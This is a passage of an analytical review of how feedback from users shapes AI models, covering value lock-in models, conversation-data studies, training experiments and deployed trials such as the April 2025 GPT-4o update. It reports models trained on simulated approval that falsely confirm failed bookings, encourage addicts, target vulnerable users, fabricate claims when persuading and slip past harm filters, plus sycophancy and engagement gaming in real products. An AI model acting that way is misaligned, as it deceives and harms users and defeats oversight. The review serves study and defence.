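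This shows that the loop can work with real sentences, but the researchers built in much of what it needed. They set the agents' level of trust and gave them no new evidence that could have changed their opinions. Lock-in requires people to resist good evidence, so a convergence of opinion under these conditions is not yet lock-in. Qiu and colleagues say a next step is to study agents that receive new evidence.

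They then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They could not observe users' beliefs, so they measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages. Software extracted more than five million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts in the same cluster. The main measure takes two concepts at random and finds the smallest cluster that contains both. If the whole tree holds T concepts and that cluster holds t, diversity is

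1 − log(average of T/t) / log T.

A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical. The score would be about 0.67 if the smallest shared cluster always held 1% of a tree of a million concepts. The main analysis covered only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. If using ChatGPT were simply making people more alike, it should have fallen throughout. The researchers also tested whether the trend turned downward when the website switched to a newer version of a model, which OpenAI would have trained on more recent human data. On the main measure of diversity, it turned downward at all three switches they could examine. At one of those switches, other measures gave no clear result, and one pointed slightly upward. A further analysis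 followed the heaviest 1% of users and adjusted for who they were, the date and their style of use. New versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the associations were statistically significant, and the one on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

A turn at the moment of a switch is more informative than a year-long trend, since most other influences change gradually. Publicity is also an unlikely cause, because the website usually switched some time after OpenAI's release. But several explanations remain that do not need a loop:

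- The new version may simply have behaved differently. If it declined more political questions or handled one kind of task better, users would have changed what they asked, even if OpenAI had trained it on no user data at all.
- Different people, or the same people with different tasks, may have moved between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The analysis of heavy users reduces this concern but says little about occasional users.
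- News, school terms or elections could have changed people's questions at about the same time, and with only three dates a coincidence is hard to exclude.
- Users may have been settling into habits. Someone who uses an assistant all term to prepare lessons on one religion will mention fewer concepts, and her opinions may not have narrowed at all.

The first of these is the most serious, because the data show when a new version arrived but can't separate the effect of its training on human feedback from the effects of its other differences. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised trials, which AI companies could run on their own users and outsiders could run with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. For now, the conversation data are a reason to run those trials, but only weak evidence that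 the loop exists.

### Assistants that hold people to their past values

A personal AI assistant could slow moral change even if it had only one user. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) start from the fact that an assistant learns a person's values from her history. If she relies on its advice and it stays faithful to that history, it will tend to pull her back towards the values she used to hold.

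Their model gives each user a position in a space of values. Her assistant keeps an estimate of that position, which moves a fraction u of the way towards her on every step. She moves a fraction a towards the assistant's estimate and a fraction w towards the values that best fit current social conditions. If those conditions move at a steady speed v, she ends up trailing them by

(v / w) × (1 + a / u).

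With the paper's default settings (a and u at 0.1, w at 0.05), the user trails social change by 40 steps. Without the assistant's pull, she would trail by 20. With the pull in place but the assistant updating five times as fast, she would trail by 24. Most of the extra lag therefore comes from the assistant's outdated picture of the user, and a strong pull increases it.

She may not notice, because the distance between her and her assistant settles at v/u, which does not depend on how strongly the assistant pulls on her. The assistant seems to fit her equally well whether she is keeping up with the world or falling behind it. The researchers call this a trust trap. In their model, people stop using an assistant that doesn't match their values, but here the match stays good, so they keep using it. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape by hiding any mismatch.

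The effect grows if institutions follow public opinion. Suppose laws and customs respond to people's values as fast as people respond to conditions. Under the default settings, the pace of social change, as a share of what outside forces alone would produce, would be one half without any pull from assistants and one third with it. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation because when people's values change more slowly, institutions do too, which gives people less to adapt to.

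The model produces delay more readily than permanent lock-in. After a single sudden change in conditions, the user in its basic equations always reaches the new position eventually. At the default learning rates, she closes about two-thirds of the remaining gap in 20 steps without the assistant's pull, compared with roughly 46 with a pull of 0.1 and 128 with a pull of 0.5. In one of the paper's simulations, a strongly influenced population seems trapped after a shock, but the simulation stops 120 steps later. Delay can still do lasting harm if new shocks arrive before people have recovered from the last one. The researchers kept the same people in the simulation throughout, and accept that it therefore covers only changes within one generation. Real societies change partly because young people replace old ones, and a young person has less history for an assistant to learn from.

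None of these speeds comes from data on real users. The model also assumes that an assistant always pulls users towards their past views, and some evidence contradicts this. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 *Science* experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%. The effect lasted at least two months. A loop should have the most trouble shifting deeply held beliefs like these, but the system corrected them because it drew on evidence that the believers had not supplied. The finding is also relevant to *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, in which Qiu and colleagues list fact-checking and AI abilities learned from sources other than people as forces that work against lock-in.

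Still, the experiment used a system set up to change people's minds, whereas training on approval may produce one that avoids doing so. The same persuasive power can serve other ends. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model moved towards its opinions on a policy issue. AI dialogue can weaken false beliefs, but whether everyday assistants weaken such beliefs more often than they reinforce them depends on what developers train them to do.

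### What counts as drift

To prevent their version of lock-in, Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should have less influence on a user whose values do not fit current conditions, and should update its picture of that user faster. This works in simulation, where the values that fit the conditions are known. A real assistant would need some substitute for that knowledge. The proposal also assumes that it is good for people's values to keep up with current conditions. If a society were abandoning its protections for human rights, an assistant that held people to their older values might benefit them. The researchers acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish healthy change from harmful change.

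One objection applies both to the fear that feedback will shift human values and to the fear that it will freeze them. Calling a change "drift" requires a standard by which the new values are worse or less truly people's own, and calling stability "lock-in" requires a reason to think that people's values should have changed. Few societies chose their moral development in advance, and many people in earlier centuries would have been appalled by the religious tolerance and equality that their descendants now value, but their disapproval does not show that something went wrong.

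The usual reply is to judge how the values changed and leave open which values are correct. People may have changed because of arguments and experiences that they could examine and reject, or because millions of small rewards made one attitude more comfortable than another. They may also have kept an old view after hearing the case against it, or because they never heard it. The test can rely partly on whether people endorse their values on reflection, and people with different moral views could apply it together. But it isn't neutral, because a community that values obedience to tradition may see no merit in exposing its members to every argument, and applying the test means rejecting that view. Some such standard seems unavoidable, because a developer who refuses to choose one still has to decide how quickly an assistant should update its picture of its users.

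### Why AI might make lock-in last

Past moral orders eventually gave way, often because rulers died, rivals invaded or the young disagreed with the old. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a report listed under 2022 by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could remove these causes of change. They claim that extremely long-lasting lock-in would become technically feasible, not that it will happen.

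One argument that AGI could freeze human values starts from the fact that computers can keep many copies of a file and correct errors in any of them. A detailed description of some set of values could therefore survive for as long as someone maintained the copies. An institution could also keep an unaltered copy of an AGI that understood the values at the start, and consult it whenever a new case was unclear. Otherwise the words might last while their meaning changed, as happens when courts reinterpret an old constitution.

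The institution would also need AI systems that acted faithfully on those values. Copies of a system could check one another, and if one began to deviate, the others could restore it from an earlier version. This assumes that developers can give an AI system the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. If they failed, lock-in could still occur, because a system with unintended goals could use the same methods to preserve them.

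Human institutions have to recruit successors, who may think differently from the founders. A government could avoid this source of change by using copies of the same AGI systems indefinitely to do the work of officials, soldiers and engineers.

The last condition is that no outside power is strong enough to overthrow the institution. This condition is as much political as technical, and it is probably the hardest to meet because competing states would have strong reasons to resist. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for millions of years, and perhaps far longer. Their conclusion follows fairly well if one assumes the agreement, but their argument does not include an estimate of how likely that agreement is.

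In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which can be shaped only until it cools and sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on the book, identifies three contentious claims behind this argument: that society is relatively plastic today, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history tends to show "early plasticity, later rigidity". Slavery is a counterexample to the last claim. Many societies accepted it for thousands of years before abolitionists overturned it, so a long period of rigidity can also come first. A defender of MacAskill could reply that AGI would be a new way of preventing such reversals, but the argument would then depend on the feasibility claims and get little support from history.

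Other writers who take the long-term future seriously also have doubts. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, agrees with most of MacAskill's book but objects that it uses "value lock-in" for different processes. A single power might forbid change, or competition might continue until one set of values had won, and a remedy for the first might do nothing about the second. Holden Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists this claim among the weakest points of his case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

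Feedback loops differ from both of Hanson's processes because they can hold values in place without a ruler or a winner. They are also easier to escape, as long as people can still withdraw their trust and find independent evidence. Their larger long-run effect may come from influencing what people value when they decide which lasting institutions to build. If people later changed their minds but had by then lost much of their influence over those institutions, the change might make little difference.

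## Training experiments with simulated users and audiences

Unlike records of real conversations, a training experiment can isolate the effect of feedback on a model. Researchers train an existing model further on a feedback signal they have chosen and compare its behaviour before and after. They usually simulate the users with another language model, because repeatedly collecting real people's ratings is expensive and letting a worsening assistant advise people about drugs or violence would be unethical.

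These experiments model only one direction of the feedback loop. The simulated users' ratings change the assistant, but the users start every conversation with the tastes the researchers gave them. The experiments can therefore show what an assistant learns from feedback, but not whether years of using that assistant would change a person.

### Training on simulated thumbs up and down

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already undergone safety training. They placed it in four settings (therapy talk, booking, advice and politics) and used another model to write about 128,000 opening prompts.

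In each round, the assistant answered new prompts, and a language model playing the user rated every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the assistant towards the first group and away from the second, then used the updated assistant in the next round. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

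In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as drink, gamble or steal, and gave high ratings to answers that supported them, so the assistant learned to encourage them. In one prompt, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of selling medicines from her pharmacy to pay for more cards. The trained assistant called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. In the politics setting, the assistant learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

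In the booking setting, the reservation tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and gave low ratings when the assistant reported it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky. The simulation gave them a good experience if they went ahead, which raised their later ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. The incentive in this setting is the closest to the one in the formal models, because the assistant got better ratings later by changing what the user did.

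Before training, the model rarely behaved in these ways, though it gave some bad advice and tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. A second training method gave similar results more slowly. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

### Finding the users who reward harm

Most people with a gambling problem would probably not reward a therapist for telling them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. They call users "gameable" if an assistant can get good feedback from them by harmful means. The other users gave better ratings to responsible advice. The assistant also received notes about each user, like those a memory feature might keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others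 as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the rest properly. In one test, the researchers twice gave a version trained with 10% gameable users the same message from a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of falling asleep at work. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the assistant told him to take a small dose. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it challenged his belief that he needed the drug and offered to help him plan a week without it.

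To check whether the assistant was relying on the word "gullible", the researchers tried other cues. When gameable users differed from the rest only in preferring red to blue, the assistant learned to target them even faster. The researchers think that describing a user as gullible may have made the model more careful at first. When the only clue was a faint difference in how users described their problems, the assistant struggled to identify the gameable ones from a single message but could do so over two turns.

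In another test, users in both groups opened with identical messages, so the assistant could learn about them only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others. An assistant that misidentifies users can therefore also harm people whose feedback would have discouraged the behaviour.

### Why some models learn it and others do not

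The closest replication is *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026). The researchers trained 11 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half the users in each setting were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmful a model's answers were to gameable users than to the others. This measure captures targeting well, but a model that harmed both groups equally would score zero.

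In therapy talk, larger models targeted gameable users much less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and the gap in harm, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). In the advice and politics settings, larger models targeted them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. To find out why, the researchers made the advice setting more like therapy, one feature at a time. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and greater harm. The results came close to those in therapy talk only after the researchers also added explicit notes about users' vulnerability and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to be better both at responding to a clear warning, which protects users, and at detecting that someone wants validation, which can be used against them.

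Safety training also mattered. Two models without it developed large gaps in therapy talk, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harm. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this to their training method, which compares several answers to the same prompt and so can reinforce only what a model already says fairly often. Williams and colleagues instead trained on the 10 highest-scoring of 160 conversations in each round, so even a rare harmful answer could enter the training data if it scored well. This may help explain why harm appeared so reliably in their experiment.

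In a related result, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among a model's highest-scoring answers. Suppose an assistant flatters the user in 10% of its answers. If 30% of its best-rated answers contain flattery, training on them will produce more of it, but if only 5% do, training will produce less. Feedback from the same users could therefore increase sycophancy in one assistant and reduce it in another. In the therapy experiment, larger models often earned high ratings with safer answers, and asking the user a question helped raise ratings.

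In the formal models, the incentive to change people can grow as training optimises over a longer horizon. Williams and colleagues optimised over up to 10 turns and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. However, training was unstable at that length, and they suspect that their method was too weak to exploit the longer horizon. The result is therefore poor evidence that long horizons are safe, and the prediction remains largely untested in language models.

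### Competing for customers, voters and likes

Companies also train models to persuade people who never rate an assistant. El and Zou (2025) studied this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 personas, including film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona read two versions of a text and chose one.

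One training method taught the model to imitate the versions that most of the audience preferred ("winners only" in the table below). The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models throughout to stay faithful to the source. They then used GPT-4o to flag problems in texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. The table gives the percentage flagged.

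| Behaviour | Qwen: before | Qwen: winners only | Qwen: with comments | Llama: before | Llama: winners only | Llama: with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
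| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the rates rose, but the percentages in the paper's abstract make the changes look larger and more uniform than they were. The most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or about 32 more posts in 1,024. Qwen's increase was consistent across three runs of the check, but Llama's rate fell under both training methods.

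The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. Llama trained on winners only increased sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while Llama trained with comments increased them by 5.9% and 14.0%. The election figures also combine different runs. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama trained with comments, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism come from Qwen trained on winners only, which gained 2.4% in votes. The social media figures all come from one run.

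The "increase in sales" means only that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's 56.3% of the time, 6.3 points better than an even split. The accompanying 14.0% rise in deception amounts to about three more flagged pitches in 1,024. In two of the three runs of the check, GPT-4o flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before training and after training with comments, so this particular rise could easily be noise.

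The measure of disinformation is also narrow, because GPT-4o looked only for numbers or quantitative claims that did not appear in the source. It would miss a false claim without a number, and it would flag a true figure that the model that wrote the text had remembered. Still, some of the flagged changes were real errors, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the source said at least 78.

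El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by demographic traits such as age and income. Again, the trained models won more often, and misrepresentation and populist language rose by averages of 18% and 19%. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly, and disinformation on social media rose in only one of the four training runs. So winning an audience does not always require more deception, and the kind of harm training produces depends on the audience.

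El and Zou also tested whether their results held for real people. They showed paid participants 49 pairs of product descriptions, each with one from Llama before training and one from Llama trained with comments. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result. Only 38 people made these choices, so the choices are not fully independent and the statistical test probably overstates the certainty. More importantly, the result doesn't show that participants rewarded deception. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of 49 pitches would be misleading, so something else must explain most of the preference.

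Training for persuasion over several turns produced a much larger effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, based their experiment on criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A model playing the prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Its reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief. Against a juror who began with a 10% belief in conviction, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 raised that belief by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Its made-up claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. After training, it also fabricated more when it played a seller arranging a house viewing and a nutritionist advising a patient, though it had not been trained on either task.

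Fabrication was one of the strategies most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief, but logical argument also worked. The reward did not depend on which one the model used, so training could reinforce whichever was easier to find. The persuasion task resembles everyday assistance less than therapy talk does, but its fixed evidence makes false claims much easier to identify.

### Safeguards that failed or partly worked

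Telling a model how to behave had little effect in these experiments. El and Zou's instructions to stay truthful did not prevent the increases in their table. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutor a full list of acceptable and unacceptable strategies, which reduced its use of unacceptable ones by 6% to 14% before training. Examples of clean arguments reduced it further, but both effects weakened as the prosecutor was trained on the juror's belief. The prosecutor sometimes identified a strategy as prohibited in its written reasoning shortly before using it.

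Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into their training, but this barely reduced the harm in therapy talk, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations with harmful behaviour before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting.

The booking task gave the most worrying result. The filter stopped the assistant from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking at all, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in bad weather. The filter missed this subtler tactic even though it had access to the failed reservation and was told that the user did not. Users would discover a false confirmation when they found that they had no ticket, but someone talked out of a trip may never learn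 why the assistant discouraged it.

In the therapy talk and politics experiments, the assistant still learned to behave harmfully, although the filter removed most of the harmful conversations. The remaining conversations included borderline cases that the filter had judged harmless, and training on these was apparently enough to make the assistant more harmful.

Wei and colleagues had more success when they subtracted points for every unacceptable strategy. This reduced the number of such strategies by more than half, and by 60% to 72% when they first trained the model on good examples from a stronger model. The model also became less persuasive than it did under a reward for persuasion alone. Coercive language fell more than distortion of the facts. The same model played the juror, assigned the penalties and identified the unacceptable strategies, so some of the improvement may come from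 learning which tactics the judging model misses, as happened with the booking filter.

They also trained the prosecutor to recognise its own false claims. Training for persuasion had made it worse at this, which suggests that some of its fabrications were errors rather than deliberate lies. After the extra training, it identified its false claims almost perfectly but used unacceptable strategies about as often as before, because it was still rewarded for changing the juror's mind.

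Standard tests can miss a harmful assistant before release. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language, and their most harmful models often scored about the same as the original model. For the therapy assistant trained with 2% gameable users, there was no difference. Such tests rarely include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data made the scores more misleading, because it improved them without removing the harm. Eshuijs and colleagues likewise found that most of seven safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy benchmark did predict this well in the advice setting, where harm depended on guessing what the user wanted to hear. Developers would therefore do better to inspect conversations like those in the training data, including ones with vulnerable users, than to rely on a general score.

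### Would real users give this feedback?

The main objection to these experiments is that the simulated users may reward things that real people would punish. Williams and colleagues admit that, unlike in their simulations, booking tools do not always fail and harmful decisions do not reliably lead to good experiences. In three of their four settings, the simulated user was the same model as the original assistant, so the assistant may have learned to exploit the quirks of a near copy of itself.

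They reply that their simulated users do not have to be typical. If even 2% of real people reward harmful answers, an assistant may learn to find them, and in a product with 100 million users, 2% is two million people. Some such people probably exist, because people often like to hear that they are right and rate an answer before its consequences are clear. The booking result does not depend on users being gullible, because anyone might thank an assistant for a booking that appears to have succeeded.

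This reply is a strong argument that the harm is possible, but it assumes the assistant can tell who the 2% are. Suppose a harmful answer raises a gameable user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. If the assistant cannot tell users apart, harmful answers raise the average rating only when more than half of users are gameable. If 2% are gameable, other users outnumber them 49 to 1, so targeting users with a particular cue raises the average rating only if that cue is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among other users. The notes in the 2% experiment were an almost perfect cue. The tests with fainter cues used an even mix of the two kinds of user, which is a much easier problem. Real assistants that remember months of conversation may have strong enough cues, but these experiments do not show that they do.

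Training also depends on the share of ratings that gameable users provide, which may differ from their share of the population. If gameable users were 2% of the population and rated conversations four times as often as other people, they would supply about 7.5% of the ratings. But the simulation rated every conversation on a fine scale, while real users rate few of their conversations and do so for many reasons. That noise would make a small group harder to learn from.

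A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues cite, used human evaluators rather than simulated ones and found that RLHF could make models better at convincing them that wrong answers were right. The stakes were lower, though, because the evaluators were judging factual and coding questions. El and Zou point out that real audiences might resist more than simulated ones, because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise claims they know to be false.

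Released models show a milder version of the behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with post-training did so to some extent. When the objection named an alternative, most of the post-trained models gave up answers they had held firmly as often as those they had held loosely. The comparison cannot isolate approval as the cause, because post-training changes many things at once, including how well a model holds a conversation.

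None of these experiments trained an assistant over repeated rounds of feedback from real users. Researchers could do so safely on low-stakes questions, such as whether an assistant admits it could not find a restaurant table. Some participants would rate the answer immediately, and others only after learning the outcome. Until someone runs such a trial, evidence about real feedback has to come mainly from companies' own products, as with OpenAI's April 2025 update.

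## Trials in deployed chatbots, advertising and social feeds

Companies usually test a product change by giving the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups of users, a method called A/B testing. Because the assignment is random, a difference between large groups is probably an effect of the change. Unlike the training experiments, these trials include feedback from real users. But they mostly measure the quantity the company hopes to raise, and the company decides whether to publish the results.

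### A chatbot tuned to keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on what the app's users did after each reply. One model predicted whether the user would keep talking, and another predicted whether the user would accept the reply or press a button to get a different one. A third combined the two, predicting whether the user would keep talking without asking for a different reply.

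The chatbot drafted four replies at each turn, and a reward model picked the one the user saw. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot. In a 30-day trial, each group of new users talked to the chatbot with one of the reward models or with none. The table shows the changes relative to the chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
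|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Both count as engagement, but evidently a reply can prolong a session without giving the user a reason to return. This is easy to miss in the paper's abstract, which reports that conversations became up to 70% longer in tests on groups of 10,000 new users, and that this translated to a rise of more than 30% in retention. The group with 30.3% higher retention had conversations only 16.8% longer. The largest numerical gain in length in the results section is about 54%, and part of that came from a different version of the chatbot.

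These are also relative changes. If 5 in 100 new users were normally still active after a month, a 30% rise would bring that to 6.5 in 100.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk for longer and come back because they enjoy the conversation. Users' star ratings did little to test this because 84% were the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. Top ratings and long conversations may reflect different things, or the ratings may be too uniform to carry much information.

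### Training on heart reactions

Meta went further and trained the model itself on user feedback. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on a response to leave a heart, which they do for about one response in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a large Llama 3 model on separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, varying only the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). In the live trial, each version answered at least a million prompts.

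| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The significance test treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported. The 28% rise would probably still be significant if the test accounted for this, but the 9.7% rise (p = 0.034) might not be.

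Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a more meaningful measure by converting the drop in score into a preference rate. If β is 1, a drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss, and the estimate relies on a reward model's prediction of what annotators would say.

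Responses changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people are most likely to discuss something personal. The heart reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers. It also penalised some justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. The researchers tried to filter out such cases with little success and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them.

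Training on hearts also taught the model to say goodbye. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart. With the highest weight on hearts, the model sometimes said goodbye when a user typed gibberish, and again on every later turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This is feedback gaming in a real product, because the model learned to produce a sign of a satisfying conversation without providing a satisfying conversation.

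Saying goodbye probably added few hearts. Per million responses, the highest weight produced about 20,800 more containing "bye" but only 280 more hearts. If saying goodbye doubles the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would account for about 21 of those 280. Most of the gain must then have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. Optimisation can evidently make a habit much more common even when the habit adds little to the result.

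Chai's system picked replies that kept people talking, while Meta's training made a model more likely to end the conversation. This behavior suggests that approval and engagement are different targets and that raising one may lower the other, but Han and colleagues do not report conversation length or retention for each version. They do report that people who gave hearts to a larger share of responses on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, with 8% higher odds for a difference of ten percentage points. But the trial raised that share by less than 0.03 points, and contented users may simply be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

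It isn't obvious which target is better for people. A chatbot that brings conversations to a close could help someone who would otherwise stay up chatting, but fail someone who was about to describe a serious problem. The heart signal offered little reward for telling these two users apart.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

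OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to late on 29 April, says the model became sycophantic because the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A few days after the rollback began, Fortune (2025) cited experts who saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem with no easy fix.

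The account of 2 May is more detailed and more cautious about causes. OpenAI states as fact that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, better use of memory and fresher data. Results from its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

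OpenAI presents its explanation of why the model became sycophantic as an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company thought that the combination might have caused the problem. It believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

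Neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which would have directly tested whether user feedback caused part of the sycophancy. The claim that it did therefore rests on OpenAI's judgement, which is plausible because training on simulated feedback produced similar behaviour.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users give flattering replies a thumbs-up, a test that counts those ratings will favour the flattering model for the same reason that training did. Meta's checks had the same limitation. Across ten earlier versions of its chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with actual changes in the rate of heart reactions. The scores therefore predicted heart reactions well, but the correlation is not independent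 evidence that the replies earning them were good for people.

The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025). According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success, and a candidate version called "HH" did best in A/B tests because people came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. This conflicts with OpenAI's account, which says that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, the company gave users' immediate response more weight than its own staff's doubts.

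A Wall Street Journal passage, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o with "local user preference optimization", which used comparisons between pairs of responses that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on this data did not improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, so users apparently preferred them for other reasons.

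The Journal also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had referred to such signals in a memo. This was apparently the December 2025 memo in which, according to Newsday, he asked staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation. OpenAI therefore seems to have stayed interested in user signals after the incident. But it has since replaced its main models, so these reports are weak evidence of how it trains its models now.

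### Advertising text trained on clicks

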